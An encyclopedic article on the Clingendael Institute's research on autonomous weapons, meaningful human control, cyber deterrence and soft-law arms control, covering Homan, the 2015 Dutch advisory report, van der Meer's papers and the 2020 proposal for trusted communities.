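# The Clingendael Institute's research on military AI, autonomous weapons and arms control for new technologies

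## The institute and its first work on autonomous weapons, 2010 to 2017

The Clingendael Institute (the Netherlands Institute of International Relations "Clingendael") is a think tank and training academy for international affairs in The Hague. Five smaller institutes merged to form it in 1983, according to Clingendael's *History*. The academy trains diplomats, soldiers and officials, and the researchers write policy papers, brief parliament and appear in the media. The institute's annual report for 2025, *Towards a More Resilient Europe in an Uncertain World* (2026), lists a staff of 116 and a turnover of about €21 million.

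The Security Unit, one of the institute's three research units, does most of the work on weapons. Its staff study European defence, NATO, Russia, and hybrid threats such as sabotage and disinformation. Military AI is a small part of this work. Since 2010 people at the institute have written a modest number of short papers on autonomous weapons, cyber deterrence, arms control for new technologies and AI in defence. Different people wrote these papers for different occasions, and they do not form a single programme.

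The Dutch state is by far the largest customer. According to Clingendael's list of clients, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs provided €9.2 million of the institute's income in 2016 and the Ministry of Defence €0.8 million. Total income was roughly €13.5 million. Part of the state's money was a basic subsidy, which ended on 1 January 2017. Clingendael reported that the subsidy was replaced by €800,000 a year for running public debate on foreign policy and up to €1.5 million a year from PROGRESS, a research programme for which the institute had to compete. According to a notice on TenderNed, the government's procurement site, PROGRESS was worth about €1.6 million a year, split evenly between the two ministries, and had "Security and Defence" as one of its five themes.

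Papers written under PROGRESS carry a disclaimer. Zandee and Stoetman, both of the Security Unit, write in one of theirs that they alone are responsible for the contents, which should not be read as endorsed by the ministries. The ministries clearly do have a say in the choice of subjects, since they "regularly ask" for research on topical issues, according to Clingendael's *Progress* page.

Most of the PROGRESS contract went to a consortium of Clingendael and The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), which people often confuse. HCSS is a separate institute with its own staff and accounts, though it says it began as the Clingendael Centre for Strategic Studies. The two hold an annual PROGRESS day together and have the same main clients, the two ministries, which head the list in HCSS's *Client Overview 2025* (2025) along with the national police. Clingendael also publishes an online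 magazine, *Clingendael Spectator*, in which outsiders give their own views rather than the institute's.

### Terms and rules

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN diplomats usually call it a "lethal autonomous weapon system". Meaningful human control is the requirement that people understand and influence an attack enough to be accountable for it, though how much is enough remains disputed. Arms control is the use of agreed limits on the types, numbers or uses of weapons to reduce the risk or harm of war.

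States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal meetings began in 2014. Since 2017 the talks have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus, so a few states can block decisions.

Three rules from the law of war come up repeatedly. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to verify the target, choose the weapon and timing to spare civilians, and call off the attack if circumstances change. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to check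 whether international law permits it. In the Netherlands, a committee of officers and Defence Ministry officials carries out this check.

### Kees Homan's case against killer robots

Kees Homan, a retired major general and adviser to Clingendael's security programme, wrote about autonomous weapons before most governments took up the subject. Homan (2010), in *Autonomous killer robots and ethics*, started from American drone strikes on al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Afghanistan. He was willing to call those drones killer robots, but wrote that truly autonomous ones luckily did not exist yet. The machines of 2010 had "no brains to speak of". People controlled them remotely and used them for reconnaissance, bomb disposal, warehouse work and guarding bases, and more recently for killing insurgents. Weapons developers and senior officers expected real autonomy some time after 2025.

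Homan acknowledged that war is expensive and bloody, and that robots do not tire, need no food and come home without trauma. Advocates of military robots added that they are only worthwhile if they may make their own decisions, which Homan regarded as the dangerous step. The US Army was paying Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, to build rules of engagement into robot soldiers that would keep their use of force within ethical limits.

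Homan raised several objections to this, some stronger than others. One, which he took from Arkin's critics, is that a machine could not reliably tell a bus full of soldiers from a bus full of schoolchildren, but better engineering could in principle overcome this. Another is that machines handle information without any moral context, so that ending a life comes to mean no more than unplugging a computer. He also appealed to chivalry, arguing that a soldier fights fairly by risking as much as the opponent does, and that a side with no lives at stake has little to restrain it from using force.

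The chivalry argument is too broad. It would condemn artillery as well as robots, since armies have killed from a safe distance for as long as they have had the means. The worry about restraint is separate and more serious, although it also applies to the remotely piloted drones that already existed. Homan's strongest argument was about responsibility. He held that machines will never relieve people of ethical decisions in war, however clever they become. He called automated killing perverse, predicted an arms race as robots got cheaper, and asked for international legislation and a code of ethics "before it is too late", but he did not specify what the legislation should forbid.

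### The 2015 advisory report

Governments took up the issue within a few years. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, and a group of non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In April 2015 the Dutch ministers of Foreign Affairs and Defence asked two official bodies for advice on the subject: the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the CAVV, a committee that advises on international law. Their joint report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, appeared in October 2015.

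Although it is a government advisory report, Clingendael people helped produce it. Homan was the committee's corresponding adviser. Bibi van Ginkel was a full member, representing the council's peace and security committee. That July the ICCT, a counter-terrorism centre in The Hague, described her as its own research fellow and a senior researcher at Clingendael. Two former directors of the institute, Joris Voorhoeve and Alfred van Staden, belonged to the council that adopted the text.

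The committee first sorted weapons by the human's place in the "loop", the process of deciding on an attack. With a human in the loop, a person picks the target and the weapon attacks it, as with many guided missiles. With a human on the loop, the weapon picks its own targets while a person supervises and can step in; the Patriot air-defence system can work this way. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in, and the committee counted only this kind of weapon as autonomous. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching preset criteria, after people have decided to deploy it knowing that the attack "cannot be stopped by human intervention".

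Few weapons in service met that description. The committee's main example was the Israeli Harpy, an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks those it finds. Its operators know what kind of target it will attack, and where and when it will search, but not which radar it will hit. The Harpy existed before Homan's 2010 article, so his statement that there were no lethal autonomous robots is hard to reconcile with the definition he helped to prepare five years later.

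The committee widened the loop to include what people do before and after a launch. Beforehand, they set objectives, choose and rank targets, pick a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and give the order. Afterwards, they assess the result. NATO has a six-step procedure for this. The committee held that control over the whole process could be meaningful even if nobody can stop the weapon once it is launched and it carries out the last step alone. It asked for three things: that people decide consciously and on good information, rather than press a button whenever a light comes on; that they know enough about the target, weapon and surroundings to stay within the law; and that designers, testers and trainers have done their work under realistic conditions.

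This standard was lower than campaigners wanted. The committee objected to a call by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control for commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a quick way to abort, arguing that soldiers have fought without either since the invention of the catapult. But it accepted that control weakens as a weapon operates for longer, over a wider area, with a less specific description of its target, and among more people and objects that might fit that description. A weapon that recognises vehicles by heat and shape may be acceptable at a remote front but might hit a school bus in a town.

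The committee also did not expect software to take over the legal judgements. It thought that for at least ten years no weapon would be able to distinguish a civilian who has joined the fighting from one who is firing in the air at a wedding, or to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. A commander therefore has to make these judgements before activating the weapon, and should not activate it if that is impossible.

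By the same reasoning, the committee held that accountability shifts to the commander who deploys the weapon, and possibly also to the soldier who activates it. It disagreed with Human Rights Watch, which had argued that nobody is accountable for mistakes when a machine picks the target. A commander who uses the weapon in surroundings it was not designed for, or entrusts it to untrained operators, accepts a substantial risk of war crimes, which Dutch law treats as recklessness. The committee conceded that, on the prevailing reading, the statute of the International Criminal Court does not cover recklessness. National courts can still try such cases, but only where a national prosecutor is willing to act.

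The committee rejected a moratorium as both unnecessary and unworkable. It thought one unnecessary because people would stay in the wider loop for at least a decade and existing law was adequate. It thought one unworkable because much of the technology is civilian, software spreads easily, inspectors cannot look for code as they look for plutonium, and states had not agreed on a definition of the weapons to be covered. Only five states had supported a moratorium at the CCW that April. The lack of a definition was a strong objection in 2015. The objection about civilian technology is weaker than it looks, since many ingredients of chemical weapons also have civilian uses, and the committee itself observed that states generally comply with the ban on those weapons. The committee accepted that advances in AI might change its view and advised the government to reconsider the question after five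 years.

Homan defended the committee's advice in a column for the Dutch military magazine Armex (2015). He wrote that the advice was based on its definition of autonomous weapons and its broad interpretation of human control, and conceded that there was no international agreement on either. He repeated the practical objections to a moratorium and agreed with the committee's decision to look no more than ten years ahead, even though full autonomy without human control might arrive later. In 2010 he had called automated killing perverse and demanded new law. Now he was supporting a report that saw no need for new law, and explaining why a weapon that nobody can recall may still be under human control. The column does not explain why he changed his position.

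### The government's answer and the Goalkeeper test

The ministers replied in March 2016 with *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert, 2016), which accepted the definition, the wider loop and the case against a moratorium. They also ruled out developing or using "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning weapons outside human control even in the wider loop. They gave up little by doing so, since their advisers could not see why any state would want such weapons. They promised to state, for every purchase of a weapon with autonomous functions, that the Article 36 committee had reviewed it. In November 2015 they had pressed the CCW to set up a group of governmental experts but had not found enough support, and they now planned to propose a guide to how existing law applies.

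According to the record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, members of the green party GroenLinks objected that the government was defending weapons with control only in the wider loop. They said it should insist on at least a human on the loop, and they wanted a ban on autonomous weapons.

The difference between the two positions is clearest with the Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun the Dutch navy already had on its frigates as the last defence against incoming missiles. Once the crew has switched it on, it detects a missile, selects it and fires by itself, because no human is fast enough. It is an autonomous weapon by the everyday definition but not by the 2015 definition, since an operator supervises it and can intervene. GroenLinks could accept it too.

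Yet the Advisory Council on International Affairs admitted that the operator of such a weapon may have no time to prevent a mistaken engagement and can only shut the system down afterwards. The Human Rights Watch definition, which the ministers quoted, also included weapons whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. A Goalkeeper in automatic mode comes close to that. Experts in The Hague also disagreed. In a newspaper article reproduced by HCSS, Homan still required that nobody be able to intervene, while the HCSS analyst Esther Chavannes included weapons under human supervision.

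The Goalkeeper draws few objections because it shoots at missiles from a fixed mounting on a ship, civilians are rarely in the way, and the navy trains its crews before letting them use it. These are the committee's own tests of predictability, and they explain the weapon's acceptability better than the off switch does. An equally fast and barely supervised weapon aimed at people in a city would still fall outside the 2015 definition as long as someone could switch it off.

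### The debate of November 2017

The disagreement continued on 30 November 2017, when Jan Rood, a senior research fellow at Clingendael, moderated a public debate at the Royal Institute of Engineers in The Hague. Three learned societies organised the event with Clingendael. *Autonome wapens* (2017) describes the debate. It appeared in Militaire Spectator, a military journal unrelated to Clingendael's magazine.

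Frans Osinga, an air force commodore and professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, considered a ban out of the question because the technology comes from civilian industry. He expected it to take another 20 to 30 years to mature, and worried that it might destabilise relations between states or reach armed groups. He also thought that its adoption would be slowed because commanders want to be in control and the Netherlands never buys in haste. Leon Kester of the research organisation TNO was confident that people would keep moral control, even over AI more intelligent than themselves, provided such systems never pursue goals of their own. But he acknowledged that a working model of meaningful control is hard to design, and that systems would have to understand what they are doing, which AI researchers still knew little about.

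Miriam Struyk of the peace organisation PAX was not reassured. She said that faith in technical remedies had turned out badly before, and that people must always be able to call a weapon back. That is possible with the Goalkeeper, at least on paper, but not with the Harpy. PAX wanted a treaty that would define meaningful human control and provide for its enforcement. By then 22 countries had called for a ban, up from five in the spring of 2015, though the United States, Russia, Britain and Israel seemed to want no regulation.

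Rood, who moderated the evening, took no side. He concluded that the real subject was human beings, who cannot keep up with the technology but on whom everyone still depends. A Clingendael proposal for regulating these weapons followed in 2020. In the meantime, the institute's work on new means of conflict was written mostly by Sico van der Meer, who wrote about cyber-attacks.

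## Sico van der Meer on deterring cyber-attacks, 2015 to 2020

Sico van der Meer is a senior research fellow at Clingendael who works on weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and hybrid conflict, according to the institute's profile, *Sico van der Meer*. He trained as a historian, began his career as a journalist, and teaches a course at Leiden University on the politics of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2016 he was seconded to the Foreign Ministry's task force on international cyber policy, according to his Clingendael Spectator profile, which gave him direct experience of some of the diplomacy he recommends. Neither profile lists AI among his subjects, and searches under his name in English and Dutch found nothing by him on AI or autonomous weapons. His cyber papers are still relevant to arms control for new technologies, because controlling hacking tools raises the same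 practical problems that the 2015 advisory committee saw in a moratorium on autonomous weapons.

### Denial, retaliation and signalling

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by convincing it that the attack would fail, or that the likely gain would not justify the effort and the punishment that may follow. In *Deterrence of Cyber-Attacks in International Relations* (2017), Van der Meer described three ways a state can do this. Denial makes an attack harder and less likely to succeed. Retaliation raises the punishment. Signalling lets the attacker know that the victim has identified it, which makes punishment look more likely. Parts of the article come from an earlier book chapter, *Defence, Deterrence, and Diplomacy* (2016), and his views changed little from one paper to the next.

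Denial consists of ordinary computer security measures such as firewalls, encryption, strict log-ins, monitoring, and "honeypots", which are decoys that look vulnerable and record how intruders operate. These measures provoke nobody, but they are expensive and never finished, and one employee who opens an infected file can undo them. In *Enhancing International Cyber Security* (2015), van der Meer cited a Dutch government estimate that about 35 percent of computer users had no antivirus software. Attackers also choose when to strike. When defenders close one gap, attackers look for another or for an easier victim, and those determined to reach a particular target try harder.

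Retaliation can mean sanctions, a counter-attack on the attacker's networks, a covert operation or a military strike. Van der Meer saw problems with each. Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them as well as the target, and the target has no reason to stop unless it knows what would end them. Counter-attacks can spread, since a strike on a government network may also knock out a hospital or a water plant, making the original victim look like the culprit. Military force is plausible only after a very destructive attack or against a much weaker state.

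Threats of retaliation also require red lines. A state that announces one has to act whenever someone crosses it, even at a bad moment, or nobody will believe its next one. An attacker who wants a conflict could cross the line on purpose while posing as someone else.

The main obstacle to retaliation is attribution, which means establishing, and sometimes publicly stating, who carried out an attack. Hackers work through chains of other people's computers, so the address an attack comes from may belong to someone who knows nothing about it. Some states hire criminals, some criminals pretend to work for states, and other attackers plant false clues, such as phrases in another country's language. Identifying the attacker therefore takes time, and a government that retaliates before it is sure may hit an innocent country. Attackers know that few governments will take that risk, so even the threat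 of severe punishment does little to deter them, because it will probably never be carried out.

In late 2018, van der Meer wrote in *State-level responses to massive cyber-attacks* that indisputable attribution seemed increasingly feasible, though he also cited two recent attacks that involved false clues, on the French broadcaster TV5 in 2015 and on the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Even with better forensics, a state must still decide whether to publish its evidence. Publishing it can reveal how an intelligence service works. Without it, the accused state denies everything and other governments may condemn the response.

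Signalling needs less proof than retaliation. The victim tells the attacker, privately or in public, that it knows what happened and will not put up with it. Van der Meer had set out the idea in a December 2015 brief, *Signalling as a foreign policy instrument to deter cyber aggression*. He thought it suited cyber-attacks especially well because it takes away the anonymity that, along with low cost, makes them so attractive. He placed it between denial and retaliation in cost, risk and effect. But he admitted that a signal makes little impression unless retaliation might follow. Signalling is therefore less of a separate method than his ranking suggests, and it works only as well as the threat behind it, except against governments that mind the embarrassment itself.

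### Seven responses to a large attack

The 2018 paper turned this scheme into a list of seven ways a state can respond to a massive cyber-attack, ordered roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Benefit | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the attack and improve security | No escalation | The attacker may see an invitation to do more | First US reaction to the 2015 theft of data on over 21 million people from its personnel office |
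| Diplomatic protest, including expulsions | Exposes the attacker with little risk | Mostly symbolic, so unlikely to deter | US expulsion of 35 Russian diplomats, 2016 |
| Indictments | Show publicly that the victim has identified the attackers | Suspects stay at home; trials may expose intelligence methods; the other state may bring false charges against companies | US charges against five Chinese officers in 2014 and seven Russian officers in 2018 |
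| Political and economic sanctions | Can hurt states that depend on trade | Countersanctions; no change of behaviour without clear terms for lifting them | US blacklisting of Russian organisations and individuals, March 2018 |
| Open counter-attack in cyberspace | Shows that attacks have consequences | Tit-for-tat attacks, damage to bystanders, foreign condemnation | None known |
| Covert counter-attack in cyberspace | Leaves the attacker guessing which faults are retaliation | The attacker may strike back over faults the victim did not cause | Possibly North Korea's internet failures after the 2014 Sony hack |
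| Conventional military strike | An unmistakable message | Military escalation, condemnation if the strike is disproportionate | None known in 2018 |

The responses are not listed in a strict order. Van der Meer put covert counter-attacks after open ones, although he thought secrecy might prevent escalation. But in general, the responses that hurt an attacker most are also the most dangerous, and he offered no method for choosing among them other than careful deliberation between ministries. He advised small states to act with allies in the EU or NATO.

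Most of the examples are American because the United States had experimented most openly with responses, and they are not encouraging. None of the officers charged by American prosecutors had yet appeared in court. Van der Meer doubted that the short sanctions list of March 2018 would stop Russian attacks. No response had proved "unconditionally effective", and he wondered whether anyone could deter cyber-attacks at all, "except perhaps at a very high cost".

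### The Russian operation against the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is based in The Hague. Clingendael mentions Russian attempts to hack it in an article on hybrid warfare. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, trying to get into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked nearby. The Netherlands expelled them. In October the Dutch government made the case public, naming the men and showing photographs of their equipment. The United States announced its indictment of seven GRU officers the same day. In July 2020 the EU imposed travel bans and asset freezes on the four men in its first sanctions for cyber-attacks.

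The Netherlands and its allies thus used the second, third and fourth responses on van der Meer's list. His paper appeared two months after the disclosure and cites the American indictment, but it does not discuss the operation in The Hague.

Attribution was unusually easy in this case because the officers had come in person. Investigators didn't have to follow a trail through hacked computers, and the government could show what it had found in the car without revealing much about its sources. Most attackers operate from their own countries, so the case is a poor guide to how exposure works in general.

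The effect of the response is also hard to judge. The break-in failed because counter-intelligence officers stopped it, which is a form of denial. Exposure made the four men much less useful for secret work abroad. The sanctions took more than two years, whereas van der Meer had written that a response should ideally be immediate. The sanctions probably mattered little to Russian officers who were unlikely to return to the EU anyway. The GRU may have become more careful, or it may only have learned to operate farther from its targets.

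### Arms races and norms

Van der Meer expected deterrence to help in the short term but make matters worse later. In the 2015 article he argued that states which arm themselves to deter each other may start a cyber arms race, and that small incidents can grow into larger ones because deterrence obliges states to answer attacks. He wanted states to keep spending on security, hold back on offensive capabilities and put more work into diplomacy, which is slower but might last.

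Van der Meer used "diplomacy" mainly to mean confidence-building measures and norms. Confidence-building measures, such as agreements to cooperate when an attack occurs, make states more predictable to one another so that a misunderstanding does not become a crisis. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had already adopted a set of them. Norms are shared expectations about what states may do. A UN group of governmental experts was drafting some for cyberspace, and the *Tallinn Manual*, a NATO-linked study, examined how existing international law applies there.

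Van der Meer considered a binding treaty unrealistic because states disagreed about what cybersecurity is and how open the internet should be, and because nobody could verify compliance. He conceded that non-binding norms are difficult too, since they depend on trust, and technology companies and activists who want governments to keep out of the internet also need a say. Non-binding rules came up again in Clingendael's 2020 work on autonomous weapons.

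Van der Meer's main evidence that norms can work was the norm against using nuclear weapons, which has helped make their use almost unthinkable. The comparison is weak because everyone would notice a nuclear explosion, whereas cyber-attacks happen every day and the attackers deny them. The nuclear norm also developed alongside threats of massive retaliation, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from the norm. A norm against cyber-attacks would depend on attribution too, since a state can break it without consequences if nobody can show that it did. The difficulty of attribution therefore weakens diplomacy as well as retaliation, although a mistake does less harm in diplomacy than in a counter-attack.

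The norm he examined most closely was due diligence, a state's duty to ensure that nobody uses its territory to harm other states. In *How states could respond to non-state cyber-attackers* (2020), he applied it to criminals and hired hackers, whom governments increasingly hide behind. UN experts had accepted in 2015 that the principle applies in cyberspace, but states disagreed about what it requires. Countries with extensive digital infrastructure feared they would carry most of the burden, because foreign hackers often misuse their servers.

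The 2020 paper also lists seven responses. The last five, which range from diplomatic protest to military force, largely repeat the earlier list, but the first two are new. The victim can ask the state where the hackers are working to stop them, and if that state is willing but unable, the victim can send experts or help build up its police. Neither step involves accusing that state's government, so there is hardly any risk of a hostile reaction.

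This is probably van der Meer's most useful contribution on attribution. Showing that a government received a request and did nothing is much easier than proving that it ordered an attack, which is very hard, provided there is good evidence that the hackers are on its territory. The weakness is that international law is unclear on what the victim may do next. Van der Meer wanted the UN talks to settle this, and advised restraint with counter-attacks and military force in the meantime.

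### Offensive operations or better attribution

Van der Meer turned to Dutch policy in *The need for balancing offensive and defensive cyber operations* (2019). The United States had adopted "persistent engagement" in 2018, a strategy under which its cyber forces enter foreign networks to find and stop attacks before they begin. According to Faesen and Lassche's *Persistent engagement in het cyberdomein* (2020), an early test of the strategy took the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll factory, offline in autumn 2018. They wrote that supporters expect the strategy to bring stability, more credible deterrence and clearer red lines. Critics worry that the two sides will communicate too little or too much.

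Van der Meer agreed with the critics. He argued that if many states break into each other's networks as a precaution, some will mistake spying for an attack, and others will do damage by accident. Offensive tools also leak. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 used material stolen from the US National Security Agency.

Dutch diplomats promoted restraint at the UN, while the country's Defence Cyber Command had an open assignment to develop offensive weapons. Dutch intelligence services had got into the networks of the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear, and had played a small part in Stuxnet, the sabotage of an Iranian nuclear site that came to light in 2010. Van der Meer thought that continuing to pursue both restraint and offence might damage Dutch credibility, and wanted parliament and ministers to make a deliberate choice. He suggested investing with allies and companies in attribution,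 exposure and sanctions, but not in offensive capabilities for pre-emptive operations or rapid retaliation.

This choice is less clear-cut than it sounds, because governments often learn who attacked them by breaking into the attackers' networks. One example is the Cozy Bear operation, which van der Meer cited to show that offensive operations were not taboo in the Netherlands. A state that wants excellent attribution needs some of the same skills and access as a state that wants to attack, and the other side cannot easily tell which it is facing. In his 2020 paper, van der Meer suggests that secretly entering hackers' computers and sabotaging their work may be more effective than destroying the machines. That comes close to the American strategy he had warned against six months earlier. He could still argue more narrowly that the Netherlands should enter foreign networks to identify attackers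 but rarely do damage there.

### Whether exposure and sanctions deter

Governments have since exposed and sanctioned many more hackers, but researchers still cannot say how well this works. In *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, Hurel and Mott (2025) found it unclear whether deterrence has made attacks on vital infrastructure less frequent or less severe. Part of the difficulty is that when deterrence succeeds, nothing happens, as Pijpers and Arnold (2025) point out in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence*, and it is hard to show why something did not happen. A steady rate of attacks does not prove that sanctions are useless, since there might have been more attacks without them.

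Both studies note that no catastrophic cyber-attack has occurred, while smaller intrusions continue. States may be holding back from the worst attacks because they fear a military response, or they may have had no reason to launch one. Smaller operations rarely bring a punishment that outweighs the gain. Van der Meer wrote about "massive" attacks, but several of his examples, such as the theft of personnel files and the Sony hack, were well short of war. Exposure and sanctions have to deter these smaller attacks, and the record gives little reason for confidence that they can.

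Siebens and Pytlak (2025), in *Beyond Denial*, a report for the Stimson Center in Washington, argue from the same record that defence alone has not deterred attackers, and that states should announce red lines and punish those who cross them. They think governments mainly lack resolve. They agree with van der Meer about coalitions and attribution, and want states to adopt common standards of evidence. They are more optimistic about red lines than he was, but it is still true, as he objected, that a government that draws one and then hesitates is worse off than before. Microsoft, a frequent target of state hackers, funded both this report and Hurel and Mott's.

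The Dutch government did not make the choice van der Meer asked for. The 2018 cyber strategy of Defensie, the Dutch Ministry of Defence, already included both attribution and deterrence through military power. In a newer strategy, Defensie concedes that deterrence in cyberspace is still too weak, much as van der Meer had feared. The newer strategy includes publicising attacks and the methods behind them where possible, which he would welcome, but also military cyber operations to protect the Netherlands and support its allies. According to Security Management's *Defensie vergroot slagkracht in cyberdomein*, defence minister Brekelmans said the ministry's new cyber strategy meant choosing a more offensive approach.

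## The 2020 proposal for regulating autonomous weapons, and what followed

In March 2020 *Managing RAS*, by Klijn and Okano-Heijmans, proposed a way for the Dutch government to work on rules for autonomous weapons without waiting for a treaty. "RAS" stands for robotic and autonomous systems, meaning all military machines with some autonomy, armed or not. Klijn and Okano-Heijmans worked at Clingendael, but they wrote the paper for an HCSS project for the Royal Netherlands Army, and Bianca Torossian of HCSS contributed to it. They drew on a meeting of experts at Clingendael on 13 November 2019.

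### Which machines are controversial

Most of these machines need no arms control. Klijn and Okano-Heijmans drew a grid to find the ones that might, with four uses on one axis and six levels of automation on the other. The uses are service and support, information and intelligence, defensive force, and offensive force. The levels are remote control, operator assistance, partial automation, conditional automation, high automation, and full automation.

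The 2020 proposal places the controversy in four of the 24 combinations, those that pair defensive or offensive force with high or full automation. A fully automated supply vehicle falls outside these four because it uses no force, and a partially automated escort system does because people still do much of the work. The proposal shades the grid by degree of controversy and presents it only as a rough picture.

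The grid shows how little of military robotics is in dispute, but it cannot separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. It leaves out the target, the surroundings and the duration of use, the factors the 2015 advisory committee relied on, so it places the widely accepted Goalkeeper in a controversial cell. It also makes intelligence systems look harmless. Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve would count as "information and intelligence", but in practice it may determine whom an army attacks.

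### Why principles before rules

Klijn and Okano-Heijmans thought a treaty was out of reach for several reasons, including the lack of an agreed definition of autonomous weapons, which the 2015 committee had also cited as a reason against a moratorium. Autonomy is a changing function that many kinds of weapon can have, and even governments that wanted a ban could not say exactly what it would cover.

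Private companies were also ahead of governments. Armed forces used to develop technology that civilians later adopted, but now they often adopt civilian technology instead, which the paper calls "spin-in". Officials therefore have to learn from companies before they can regulate them.

Maaike Verbruggen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel had raised a further problem at the expert meeting, the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well, but by the time the effects are known, the technology is too entrenched for society to control.

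Finally, the great powers were unwilling. The United States, Russia and Israel still opposed a ban. China nominally supported one, but only on using the weapons, and was pursuing military AI. The United States was also leaving existing agreements, including the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Klijn and Okano-Heijmans called the prospect of a comprehensive arrangement "extremely dim". They advised starting with principles and then deriving rules from them. They also stretched the term "arms control" to include merely monitoring developments, and suggested "white-listing", or listing the permitted uses instead of the forbidden ones.

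This argument depends mostly on the great powers' unwillingness to accept binding rules. The Collingridge dilemma alone would favour imposing binding rules early, because if control gets harder as a technology spreads, letting rules develop slowly from principles wastes the years when binding ones would be easiest to impose. Klijn and Okano-Heijmans could answer that nobody was offering binding rules, but then the dilemma adds nothing to the case for voluntary ones. White-listing doesn't avoid the problem of definition either, since a list of permitted uses restrains nobody unless all other uses are banned.

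They also argued that binding law deals with the final stage, when armies deploy a weapon, and so comes too late to influence designers. That is not true of all binding law. The paper's footnotes cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also prohibits developing and producing the weapons, and the Ottawa treaty on landmines, which prohibits producing them. Their argument does hold for a civilian laboratory whose software somebody else later puts into a weapon, because that is harder to regulate by treaty.

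### Hard law, soft law and voluntary instruments

Klijn and Okano-Heijmans compared three kinds of instrument, using what they had heard from the experts.

| Instrument | Strengths | Weaknesses and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hard law: binding treaties between states | Clear obligations; parliaments debate and ratify them | Slow, with long disputes over definitions; states may not enforce them; mostly leaves out companies and armed groups; may hamper civilian technology |
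| Soft law: politically binding codes of conduct and confidence-building measures | Easier to agree on; can include companies; may grow into wider norms | Hard to enforce; open to misuse |
| Voluntary instruments: non-binding principles and exchanges of good practice | Easy to join and adapt; build trust; may prepare later rules | Easy to ignore or leave; new political leaders may lose interest; too many parallel agreements |

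The difference between soft and voluntary regulation is small. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's code of conduct on military matters and the Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles both consist of principles, but the first is politically binding on all the organization's members, while the second is voluntary.

They concluded that soft and voluntary instruments were "probably the highest attainable goal". Some of their experts had objected that promises are easy to make, and they accepted that distrust between states might defeat even these modest efforts. Binding rules do not guarantee compliance either. By their account, only a handful of states carry out the weapon reviews that Article 36 already requires.

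### Trusted communities

The paper's most distinctive proposal was the "trusted community", a closed forum in which a fixed group of officials, companies, lawyers and researchers would meet regularly, share sensitive information and prepare norms. Political scientists had long written about "epistemic communities", groups of scientists who influence policy through their shared expertise. Klijn and Okano-Heijmans wanted to include more than scientists. Companies would bring technical knowledge, and officials would make sure governments helped shape the norms instead of receiving them from industry.

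They meant the forum to supplement the CCW talks, where companies had only a minor role. Dutch diplomats would learn what was technically possible before they negotiated, and small firms would find out who might misuse their products. The forum could also develop technical safeguards. They gave the example of Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a component that blocks lethal actions that would be illegal or unethical. Homan had discussed Arkin's work in 2010.

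The idea came from Okano-Heijmans's earlier work on export controls with Brigitte Dekker, and the paper's two American models reflect that work. One is the Transglobal Secure Collaboration Participation, in which government departments and defence contractors have worked since 2002 on exchanging sensitive data safely. The United States and Britain started it, and the Dutch Ministry of Defence is a member. The other is the US Commerce Department's Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee, in which officials, companies and academics advise on export controls for new technologies.

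Neither example is a close match. Everyone who joins a scheme for exchanging data safely wants the data to be safe. The Commerce Department committee advises a government that can turn its advice into binding export rules, so it supports hard law rather than replacing it. A forum on autonomous weapons would have to persuade companies to give up sales, or armies to give up an advantage, with no authority backing it.

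The paper acknowledged several drawbacks: trust takes years to build, members from the same industry are competitors, several parallel forums could confuse companies, and any closed forum puts outsiders at a disadvantage. It also noted that Europeans have long distrusted close ties between government and industry, but argued that new technology and geopolitical tension had given both sides similar problems. It did not resolve the conflict of interest that arises when weapons manufacturers help to write the norms for their own products in private. Including peace organisations would help, but the paper supported including them only in the wider debate and left them out of its description of the forum's members.

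Klijn and Okano-Heijmans used a principle that the CCW states had adopted in 2019 as their worked example. Under this principle, interaction between humans and machines at various stages of a weapon's life should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. The amount of interaction needed depends on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. Klijn and Okano-Heijmans assigned each part of the principle to the groups with the relevant knowledge or responsibility. Industry can judge what is possible at each stage of a weapon's life, and manufacturers know its characteristics and capabilities. The armed forces know the operational context, and governments are responsible for compliance with the law.

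This makes a good case for bringing these people together. A commander needs to learn from the manufacturer how often a weapon mistakes a bus for an army truck, and the manufacturer needs to know whether the army will use it near a town. But the example shows only that each group has facts the others need. States mainly disagree about how much human control is enough, and governments will still have to settle that among themselves after the forum has collected all the facts.

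### The case for firmer rules

Clingendael's magazine, *Clingendael Spectator*, published people who approached the subject differently. One was Daan Kayser, who leads the work on autonomous weapons at PAX, which had called for a treaty at the 2017 debate in The Hague. His author page lists two articles, one on whether the technology sector should prevent killer robots and the other on how much autonomy to give weapons.

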